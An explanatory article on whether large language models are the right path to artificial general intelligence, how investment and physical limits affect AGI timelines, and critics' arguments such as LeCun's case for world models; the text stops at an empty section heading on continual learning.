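# Does the AGI timeline depend on large language models being the right path, and what can money change?

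## What does it mean to ask whether large language models lead to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Many forecasts of when AGI will arrive assume that LLMs will reach it with more computing power and better training. Such a forecast, or "timeline", is a probability distribution over dates, though people often quote only its median. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the infrastructure to train and run AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

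If LLMs are the wrong route to AGI, money spent on them may buy useful products but not AGI. Whether or not they are the right route, the money may also achieve less than hoped because chips, power supplies and long experiments take time, and a larger budget can shorten that time only to a point. These two concerns are easy to confuse, partly because "LLM" and "AGI" are both loosely defined.

### How developers build an LLM

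An LLM consists of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. It takes in a passage of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Most current models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the model draw on the most relevant parts of the text when it predicts the next token.

The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they make them, so the fullest account comes from an open project. In November 2026, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models with their data, code and training logs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the models were made, stage by stage. The largest has about 375 billion weights, with about 23 billion of them active for any one token.

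Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model assigns probabilities to the next token in a passage, and the training software then adjusts the weights so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, training lowers the loss, or log-perplexity:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The loss would be zero only if the model gave every true next token a probability of one. K2's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Some of this was synthetic, and the team's own software generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining.

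Mid-training is a shorter stage that keeps the same objective but uses about 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully. During this stage, the team increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens and added records of AI agents carrying out tasks to the training data.

Post-training changes the objective. Under reinforcement learning, the model acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from human preferences, as it did for InstructGPT and then ChatGPT in November 2022 (*From BERT to Frontier Agents*, 2026), or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly or a mathematical answer is right. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model this way, one each for search, office-style knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each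 copy worked inside an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. Post-training took 13.3 days in total.

After that the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the amount of computing power used on each question can still vary. A "reasoning" model writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and longer chains take more computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model considered and rejected a pencil and a candle before answering "a coffee bean".

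Finally, developers wrap the model in ordinary software called "scaffolding". This software passes the model's output to a web browser, a code interpreter or a memory store, returns the result to the model, and repeats until the task ends. A model that pursues a goal in such a loop is called an AI agent.

### Where the language model stops

The K2 Team still calls the result of the whole training sequence a large language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The definition matters because each side in the dispute about AGI can win by changing what the term "large language model" covers.

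A post that OpenAI published on its pretraining progress takes a broad view of what counts as an LLM. It describes developers pretraining a predictor on a very large body of data, then using prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to "elicit" abilities that the predictor already has. If so, a modern agent is largely the product of pretraining, and its successes count as successes for LLMs. The post uses loss to measure progress, but it acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning raises capability drastically without lowering the loss at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the gains since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs. The two accounts are compatible, since post-training may elicit abilities that the model gained in pretraining. But a reader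 who thinks of an LLM as only a text predictor will credit the recent gains to something else.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the reliance on scale, examined leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He found a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points of hand-written if-then logic, and concluded that the agent works better because it is "NOT a pure LLM" but "neurosymbolic", a combination of neural networks and explicit rules. The code shows that the product is more than a network, but not how much of its performance comes from the rules. Measuring that would require running the same software with a weaker model, and the same model in simpler software, and Marcus reports no such comparison.

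Under the wide boundary, any AGI that contains a text predictor counts as a success for LLMs, while under the narrow one no product on the market is an LLM, so no success could count against the critic. Since the question here is partly about money, the most useful boundary follows the spending. A system is on the LLM path if its core is still a pretrained predictor and a better predictor would still improve the whole system. Claude Code meets that standard, even with its rules. A system that used a language model only to handle English, and did its learning and planning elsewhere, would not.

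### Three claims about what suffices

Even with the boundary fixed, "LLMs will lead to AGI" can mean quite different things. People who argue about it are usually defending or attacking one of these:

1. Scale alone suffices. The present recipe, with more computing power, more data and larger models, reaches AGI.
2. LLMs plus improvements of the usual kind suffice. The pretrained predictor stays at the core, and developers go on adding to it as they have done so far.
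3. AGI needs a different approach, meaning another basic method by which the system is built and learns.

Anyone who accepts that scale alone suffices must also accept that scale plus improvements does, but the reverse does not hold, which causes a good deal of confusion. For example, a model with fixed weights cannot do continual learning, which means acquiring lasting knowledge from new experience after deployment. The news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has said there is some evidence that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems", and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Douglas seems to think that today's models lack something that someone still has to work out, and that the solution will come soon, as others have. He can therefore consistently reject "scale alone suffices" and accept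 "LLMs plus improvements suffice". Evidence that nobody can add continual learning to LLMs would count against his view, but evidence that today's models lack it does not.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is harder to classify. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026) that AGI probably needs one or two more big innovations, such as continual learning, better memory and longer-term planning. But he is sure that large foundation models (the broader family to which LLMs belong) will be a key component of the final system, and he rejects the view that they are a dead end. For him, the open question is whether they will be the only component. Whether this is claim 2 or claim 3 depends on how broadly we read the word "usual". Hassabis accepts claim 2 if it covers any addition that leaves the pretrained model at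 the core, but he belongs with the sceptics if it covers only minor tuning.

Improvements so far have been rather laborious. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes progress at the frontier as the result of many manual decisions about training data, and expects this piecemeal work to continue even without a breakthrough. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) points to a supply chain of companies that build practice environments in which models learn to navigate a browser or make a financial model in Excel. It considers this hard to reconcile with short timelines, because if models that learn as humans do were close, they would pick up such skills on the job and the practice would be pointless. This objection applies to claim 2 as well as claim 1, because it concerns whether teaching a model many separate skills ever produces general ability.

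Surveys can easily blur the same distinctions. In a 2025 study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the sample was 475 people, two-thirds of them academics. The question was about scaling, and about current AI approaches in general rather than LLMs in particular. Douglas could have answered "unlikely" too. The Decoder reported another result from the study that is more relevant to claim 3. Sixty per cent thought that human-like thinking would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic, that is, based on explicit rules and representations.

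"A different approach" can also mean several things. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the first AGIs may still come from deep learning, though not from LLMs, whereas Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares the two views and argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks either way. The closer the new approach is to the old one, the more of today's chips and expertise will carry over to it.

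The best path to AGI is also not necessarily the first to reach it, and a timeline depends only on when the first one does. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reviews start-ups that are betting on alternatives to LLMs, and acknowledges that LLMs may reach AGI before any of the alternatives mature. LeCun could be right that his design learns more efficiently, and LLMs could still get there first.

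### Which AGI?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

Hassabis sets the bar much higher. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". It could come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. He also includes physical intelligence, the control athletes have over their bodies. When Kantrowitz suggested that this describes superintelligence, Hassabis disagreed, arguing that individual humans have done these things with ordinary human brains.

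The third definition comes from a survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The survey's forecasts of AGI are also indirect, because respondents predicted when more than half of its panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it does.

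Suppose an AI outperforms nearly all professionals at every desk job, at twice the cost of their labour, but has no body and has never had an idea on the level of Einstein's. It meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI but not Hassabis's. Whether it meets OpenAI's depends on how much "economically valuable work" is manual, which the charter doesn't specify. A system that does most valuable work better than people but is a poor trial lawyer would meet OpenAI's definition but fail the Institute's, because the Institute's criteria use the word "every". A machine with Einstein's originality and an athlete's body would meet Hassabis's definition even if it cost twenty times as much as a person, but at that price it would fail the Institute's.

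Comparisons between forecasters therefore need care. FutureSearch tracked how several people's timelines changed, using a common definition of AGI as the point when most purely cognitive labour is automatable at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer. It conceded that the fit was "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. The definition also affects whether large language models count as leading to AGI. Hassabis calls learning "almost a defining feature" of AGI, so on his view a model that cannot learn after deployment would not qualify, but on the Forecasting Research Institute's criteria it would fall short only if some occupation turns out to need that ability.

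### Two arguments that money will not bring AGI

The wrong-path argument runs as follows.

1. AGI requires some ability that present LLMs lack, such as lasting learning from a small amount of new experience.
2. Neither scale nor improvements of the usual kind can give that ability to a system built around a pretrained predictor.
3. Money spent on LLMs buys only scale and improvements of the usual kind.
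4. Therefore money spent on LLMs will not produce AGI, however much of it there is.

The limits argument has a different shape.

1. On any approach, AGI requires at least a certain amount of computing power, data, energy and experimental time.
2. Physical, temporal and financial facts cap what anyone can assemble by a given date.
3. For the date in question, the cap lies below the requirement.
4. Therefore no amount of spending will produce AGI by that date.

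A crude formula shows the difference between the limits argument and the wrong-path argument. Treat all the inputs as a single quantity. Let $R(t)$ be the least amount that would produce AGI with the methods known at date $t$, and $S(t)$ the most that anyone could assemble by then at any price. AGI is possible at $t$ only if $S(t) \geq R(t)$. According to the limits argument, $S(t)$ is still too small, but $S$ could grow and better methods could reduce $R$. According to the wrong-path argument, $R$ is infinite as long as the methods are those of LLMs. Unlimited free chips and electricity would relieve at least some of the limits, but on the wrong path they would achieve nothing, except perhaps by accident.

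Most disputes about AGI and money are about one of these premises. The dispute over whether AGI needs continual learning or a world model (a learned internal model of how the world will change, especially after an action) is about premise 1 of the wrong-path argument, and the choice of how to define AGI settles part of it. Critics' theories of what text prediction cannot teach support premise 2, and the main test of that premise is what LLMs have gone on to do. Premise 3 can be disputed, even though it looks almost trivial, because the chips, trained staff and AI research assistants that companies acquire for LLMs might help somebody find the other approach.

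In the limits argument, premise 1 depends on how much capability each further increase in inputs yields. Researchers estimate this for LLMs with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data and computing power. Disputes about chip supply, electricity, construction times and credit concern premise 2. Premise 3 compares the two quantities at a particular date, so it can be true for 2028 but false for 2040.

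Someone can accept the argument that large language models are the wrong path to AGI and still expect AGI within a few years, if they think a different approach is nearly ready. The argument implies a late timeline only if we also assume that the replacement will take a long time to develop.

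## How does the answer change a forecast of when AGI arrives?

A doubt about LLMs doesn't give a date by itself. To get one, we need to know how likely LLMs are to be the right path and how soon AGI would come if they are not. Let $q$ be the probability that LLMs, with improvements of the usual kind, can reach AGI. Let $F_1(t)$ be the chance that AGI arrives by date $t$ if they can, and $F_2(t)$ the chance that it arrives by then if they cannot. The forecast is a weighted average of the two:

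$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = q\,F_1(t) + (1-q)\,F_2(t)$$

This is a rule of probability, not a theory about AI, so people who accept the definitions can disagree only about the inputs.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2032 is 60 per cent if LLMs are the right path and 15 per cent if they are not. Someone who thinks LLMs are probably the right path, with $q$ at 70 per cent, should then forecast

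$$0.7 \times 0.60 + 0.3 \times 0.15 = 46.5\%$$

A sceptic who sets $q$ at 30 per cent gets a forecast of 28.5 per cent. The two values of $q$ differ by 40 points, but the forecasts differ by only 18, because the difference in $q$ is multiplied by the gap between $F_1$ and $F_2$. If AGI based on a successor to LLMs were just as close as AGI based on LLMs, the gap would be zero and the path would make no difference to the date.

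If extra spending on LLMs raises $F_1$ to 70 per cent and leaves $F_2$ unchanged, the forecast rises by $q$ times ten points, which is 7 points for the believer and 3 for the sceptic. For someone with $q$ at zero, it would not rise whatever the budget, which is the wrong-path argument in numerical form. The limits argument is that $F_1$ may rise by less than ten points. Someone certain that LLMs are the right path may still expect extra money to raise it by only one or two points if the power stations can't be ready in time.

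The forecast should also change if nothing happens. AGI by 2032 was more likely on the LLM path than off it, so if 2032 passes without AGI, that counts against the LLM path. Bayes' rule gives the new value of $q$:

$$q' = \frac{q\,(1-F_1)}{q\,(1-F_1)+(1-q)(1-F_2)} = \frac{0.7 \times 0.40}{0.7 \times 0.40 + 0.3 \times 0.85} \approx 52\%$$

| Initial $q$ | AGI by 2032 | AGI by 2032 with extra LLM spending | $q$ if 2032 passes without AGI |
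|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 46.5% | 53.5% | about 52% |
| 30% | 28.5% | 31.5% | about 17% |

The sooner the believer expected success, the further $q$ should fall when it doesn't come. If $F_1$ had been 90 per cent instead of 60, $q$ would have fallen from 70 per cent to about 22 over the same uneventful years. So people with very short timelines have to give up on LLMs sooner than people who always expected the LLM path to be slow.

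A ten-point change in $q$ can move the median of such a forecast by more than a decade. Suppose, as an extreme case, that LLMs are certain to produce AGI by 2035 if they work, and that any other approach would take until after 2045. The median then falls before 2035 if $q$ is 55 per cent and after 2045 if $q$ is 45 per cent. Yet a forecaster with the lower $q$ still sees a 45 per cent chance of AGI by 2035.

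### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats LLMs as either the right path or irrelevant, and there are at least two ways they could be something in between.

LLMs might be one component of AGI without being its core. AGI would then have come by a different approach, but the money spent on LLMs would still have paid for one of its parts. In that case spending raises $F_2$ as well as $F_1$, and the gain from spending is

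$$\Delta P = q\,\Delta F_1 + (1-q)\,\Delta F_2$$

Suppose the spending that raised $F_1$ by ten points also raised $F_2$ by five. The sceptic's gain goes from 3 points to 6.5. This effect on other approaches is called spillover, and for a sceptic it can matter more than the direct effect. It can also be negative. If the LLM boom drew enough researchers and chips away from the alternatives to lower $F_2$ by five points, the sceptic should conclude that the spending had made AGI by 2032 half a point less likely.

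The other possibility is that LLMs can't become AGI but can do enough AI research to find what can. Then $F_2$ is itself a weighted average. Let $r$ be the chance that LLMs are capable of such research, given that they can't reach AGI themselves. If $r$ is 40 per cent, and the chance of AGI by 2032 is 30 per cent with their help and 5 per cent without it, then

$$F_2 = 0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 15\%$$

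which is the figure in the example. If LLMs then turned out to be good at this research, $F_2$ would double to 30 per cent, and the sceptic's forecast would rise from 28.5 to 39 per cent even if $q$ stayed at 30. So a sceptic about LLMs as AGI also needs an opinion about LLMs as researchers, and the two opinions could easily differ.

### How likely is it that LLMs are the right path?

There is little direct evidence about $q$, and the figures that people quote for it mostly measure something else.

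In a survey by AAAI (2025), 76 per cent of respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. The survey accompanied a report by 24 researchers and was open to the association's whole community. About a fifth of the 475 respondents were students, and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. Respondents chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose embodied AI (systems with a physical body), so the 76 per cent is probably a share of those who chose the AGI questions, not of all 475. The report warns of self-selection in its results on embodied AI, and it seems reasonable to apply the same caution to the AGI result.

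Even with a perfect sample, the figure would not give us $q$, because it is a share of people, not a probability. It would be the same whether every doubter meant a 5 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance. The question was also only about scaling, whereas $q$ allows for improvements of the usual kind.

Press coverage tended to leave out this distinction. The headline of Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* called the industry's spending a "dead end". The article quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped to organise the report, but his complaint was narrower. He thought the investment in scaling was misplaced because there was no comparable effort to understand the systems, and he said that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued.

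Progress since March 2025 has been faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the following 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, and that the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it as correct.

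Whether the respondents should have changed their minds depends on why they doubted. Those who answered "unlikely" because progress seemed to be running out have been wrong so far, but those who did so because a model with fixed weights can't learn on the job have less reason to revise, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that it can. Russell's remark also holds up better than one might think, because Todd attributes the progress to four sources (pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power at the time of use, and scaffolding for agents), and only the first is scaling in the conventional sense. The survey result is therefore weak and outdated evidence about whether LLMs with all these additions can reach AGI.

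An estimate closer to $q$ comes from the online discussion of "Foom & Doom", a series of essays in which the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that LLMs will not scale to superintelligence. An AI safety researcher commented that, if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65 per cent chance that LLMs "basically scaled" to it and were the key approach. The commenter counted reinforcement learning on agentic tasks as part of the LLM approach, so the estimate applies to the broader claim that LLMs plus the usual improvements suffice. The commenter called the estimate not very well considered, but found it hard to imagine going above 90 per cent or below 30.

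The condition "if AGI arrives before 2035" makes a large difference. Early arrival is itself evidence for whichever path was closer to success. If we assume that AGI comes through LLMs whenever LLMs are capable of it, the probability that LLMs were the path, given arrival by $t$, is

$$\frac{q\,F_1(t)}{q\,F_1(t)+(1-q)\,F_2(t)}$$

With the illustrative numbers for 2032 and $q$ at 30 per cent, this comes to $18/28.5$, or 63 per cent. So a person who thinks LLMs are probably the wrong path could give almost the same answer as the commenter. We can't work out the commenter's $q$ without their $F_1$ and $F_2$ for 2035, but it could be far below 65 per cent.

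Another participant in the discussion preferred a cut-off of 2030 or 2032, because growth in computing power must slow around then and easily available training data will run short. If LLMs have not fully automated AI research by then, this participant would take it as strong evidence that AGI needs a new approach. In the formula, most of the probability in $F_1$ falls in the years when inputs are still growing quickly, so we learn the most by waiting through those years.

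At the sceptical end, an author on the same forum gave a 5 per cent chance that the best LLMs are already generally intelligent and a 10 per cent chance that they will become so, which makes $q$ about 15 per cent, though the author would not stand by the exact numbers. But the author also thought it implausible that finding a better approach would take as long as ten years, so even this low $q$ comes with a fairly early timeline.

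### What published timelines assume

The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The project predicts a series of milestones on the way to AGI. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would dismiss all its human software engineers to keep. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets the same test for human researchers. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", the milestone closest to most definitions of AGI, can automate all white-collar work.

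*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) explains how the forecasters' model estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive. They estimate how much "effective compute" it needs, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Their original guide was the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, so the forecasters added two other guides. These are AI companies' revenue and the guide they prefer, uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' own engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain in speed is 0.5. The forecasters extrapolate the doubling of this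 gain until it reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder.

Three months later their dates moved sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

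They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which ideas are worth trying, along a straight line gives July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending engineers' own reports of uplift gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. These methods use measurements of today's LLM-based systems and the companies that build them, and assume that the trends continue far enough, so the results are much closer to $F_1$ than to the whole weighted average. Lifland and colleagues attach only one condition to the 2027 forecast, that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and so don't make it conditional on the approach.

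Leaving it out is partly defensible. The forecast requires LLMs to become excellent AI researchers but not to become AGI unaided, since a Superhuman AI Researcher could look for whatever was missing. The assumption is then about $r$ as well as $q$ and is easier to satisfy, but it could still be false. If research taste depends on the ability that LLMs are said to lack, the trend will stop short of the milestone.

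The forecasters also adjust their models' output by judgement, so the final numbers may already include some doubt about the path. In January 2026, as *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* explains, Eli Lifland put the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later than the model's forecast and the AI that can do all white-collar work 1.5 years earlier. He made the second change because the model omits the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. A reader who takes 50 per cent as the chance of such an AI before 2028, and who thinks $q$ is 60 per cent and no other approach could be ready by then, could multiply the two to get 30 per cent. That is correct if the 50 per cent assumes the LLM path is right. If it already allows for the path being wrong, multiplying counts the same doubt twice.

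Past revisions mostly reflect new measurements of how fast AI is improving. Lifland's median for AGI was 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 that November. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The three had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By November, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

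The same is true of *AI 2027*'s grades so far. Lifland and colleagues say that if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. That is impressive, since many readers thought the scenario too fast, though it rests on one organisation's estimate, and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The result supports the scenario's pace, but it raises $q$ only to the extent that people who think LLMs are the wrong path expected slower progress. A critic who expected LLMs to become superb programming tools and then stop improving would have predicted much the same progress in 2026.

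Other forecasters accept the new evidence but draw weaker conclusions from it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Scott Alexander comes closer to showing how doubts about the path affect a forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. His reasons for later dates include that existing AI may be fundamentally unsuitable in some way that its other faults now hide, and that a lack of continual learning may hold it back. He doesn't give either reason its own probability, but they help explain the eleven years between his 50 and 75 per cent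 marks. He also says that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, so his agreement with its forecasters is not independent support.

Demis Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, down from three to five, Hunt (2026) reported in October in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*. His forecast includes time for the one or two big innovations he thinks AGI probably still needs, so it can't be a simple extrapolation from today's LLMs. It is also remarkably early, given his demanding definition of AGI.

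On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist, moved his AGI forecast to an earlier date, VentureBeat reports. He had held the previous forecast for nearly two decades, since long before ChatGPT, so he can't have based it on the success of LLMs. A timeline therefore need not start from a view about LLMs, although new evidence from them can still change it.

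The much later dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of June 2026 are conditional on AGI arriving, not on the path to it. The median respondent gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. That implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 for the experts, so their unconditional median is later than 2050. The survey took place in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic.

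In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". These forecasts also leave the path to AGI implicit, since each user weighs the possible paths privately and the site combines the resulting dates. A median of 2032 could come from users who broadly agree on the early 2030s, or from one group that expects LLMs to succeed by 2028 and another that expects a different approach to take until the 2040s. News that LLMs had stalled would push back the first group's forecasts by many years but barely change the second group's.

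## Why do some researchers think AGI needs a different approach?

Critics who doubt that a system built around a pretrained predictor will become AGI give four main reasons: text contains too little about the physical world, the models stop learning once people start using them, they generalise poorly for the amount of data they consume, and their mistakes may pile up over long outputs. Many critics hold more than one of these views, but a good answer to one may not address another.

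### Impossible or merely inefficient

Any of these complaints can lead to the conclusion that LLMs cannot reach AGI, or to the weaker conclusion that they could, but only with far more data, computing power or human effort than a better method would need. A critic can easily argue for the weaker conclusion and then state the stronger one.

Some invented numbers show why this matters for money. Suppose a model fails on 20 per cent of an important class of tasks, AGI requires a failure rate of 1 per cent, and each doubling of the budget removes a tenth of the remaining failures. Getting to 1 per cent then takes more than 28 doublings, or about 360 million times the original budget. If the failure rate instead can never fall below 5 per cent, no budget is large enough.

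The first case is an example of the limits argument. A better training method would help there. If each doubling removed a third of the failures instead of a tenth, the multiple would drop from 360 million to about 170. The wrong-path argument needs the second case, so a critic who makes it has to show that there is a floor, not just that progress is expensive.

### What text leaves out

Yann LeCun's best-known argument compares the text that a model trains on with what a small child takes in through the eyes. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out one version of the sum:

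$$\text{Text: } 10^{13}\ \text{tokens} \times 0.75 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 10^{13}\ \text{bytes}$$

$$\text{Child: } 16{,}000\ \text{hours} \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 2\times 10^{6}\ \text{nerve fibres} \times 10\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

The 16,000 hours are the waking hours of a child's first four years, and the two million fibres are those of both optic nerves. LeCun concludes that the child has seen 50 times more data than the biggest LLMs (the unrounded products give about 77). The LLMs' training text is nearly all the good public text available, and would take a person 170,000 years to read. On this view, text is too scarce and carries too little information per second to teach a system how the world works.

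The ratio is uncertain because both totals are rough estimates. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives a version in which the text on the internet comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes and the child has taken in about the same amount. The child's fiftyfold advantage disappears because the text total is ten times higher in this version and the child's total is ten times lower. Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn, since an hour of looking at a wall sends as many bytes down the optic nerve as an hour of watching someone cook. People born blind receive almost none of this data, yet they grow up with general intelligence, although they do have touch, hearing and a body to move about in.

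The point about the kind of data still stands. Video is highly redundant, since each frame is mostly like the one before. LeCun counts this as an advantage, because a system can learn by predicting one part of its data from another only if the parts are related. A system that predicts what comes next in a video might learn that objects still exist when hidden and fall when unsupported, even if nobody ever wrote that down.

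But video is hard to predict, which is why LeCun proposed an alternative design. An LLM handles uncertainty by assigning a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a network must generate the frame itself and is trained to minimise average squared error, the output that minimises the expected error is the average of all the possible frames. For example, a ball that might roll left or right appears as a faint smear on both sides.

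The joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids this by never predicting the frame. Training works roughly as follows.

1. The software takes two related pieces of data, $x$ and $y$, such as one second of video and the next.
2. One network, the encoder, turns $x$ into a list of numbers $s_x$ that represents it. A second encoder turns $y$ into $s_y$.
3. A third network, the predictor, estimates $s_y$ from $s_x$. It may also receive an action $a$, such as a movement of a robot's arm.
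4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the distance between the estimate and the target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{predictor}(s_x, a) - s_y \rVert^2$$

The encoders can leave unpredictable details out of $s_y$, such as the exact flutter of each leaf on a tree, and keep the tree's position. An LLM can't leave out such details, because its loss counts every token, including a surname that no reader could have foreseen. But the encoders could also leave out too much. If both gave the same numbers for every input, the prediction would be perfect and the network would have learned nothing, so designers have to add something that keeps the representations varied. Next-token prediction doesn't have this problem, because the target is a token in the text and training can't change it.

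A JEPA that takes actions into account could also plan by estimating the results of several possible actions and choosing the one whose predicted representation is closest to a goal. LeCun thinks AGI needs this sort of world model.

One reply is that developers now train many of their models on images, audio and video as well as text, so the comparison with text alone applies to an older kind of system. Another is that text itself contains a great deal about the world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a company with a different technical approach, made this point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, describing pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text" (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*).

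Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, doesn't accept that a projection is enough. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he said that mimicking people who have a model of the world is not the same as having one. An LLM can predict what a person would say about a falling glass, whereas a world model would predict what the glass does. The two predictions agree wherever people have described the outcome correctly, which covers most of everyday physics. Sutton's distinction has some force in situations that nobody has described, because the predictions differ there.

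At least one leading developer, OpenAI, disagrees with LeCun about what AGI needs. It has abandoned video generation, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, and Brockman believes that the debate about text models is over: "it is going to go to AGI". He has an interest in saying so, but the decision suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect a lack of video generation to hold it back.

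LeCun's argument mostly shows that prediction is an inefficient way to learn. It would show that LLMs can't reach AGI only if AGI needs physical knowledge that text lacks and a pretrained predictor couldn't get that knowledge from video either. Whether AGI needs such knowledge depends on the definition. Demis Hassabis's definition requires an athlete's control of the body, while the Forecasting Research Institute's covers only desk jobs. It is doubtful that a predictor couldn't learn from video, because more computing power can at least partly make up for what a network wastes on predicting the flutter of leaves. Video is also plentiful. People upload hundreds of hours of it to YouTube every minute, so 16,000 hours is less than a day's supply.

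### Learning that lasts

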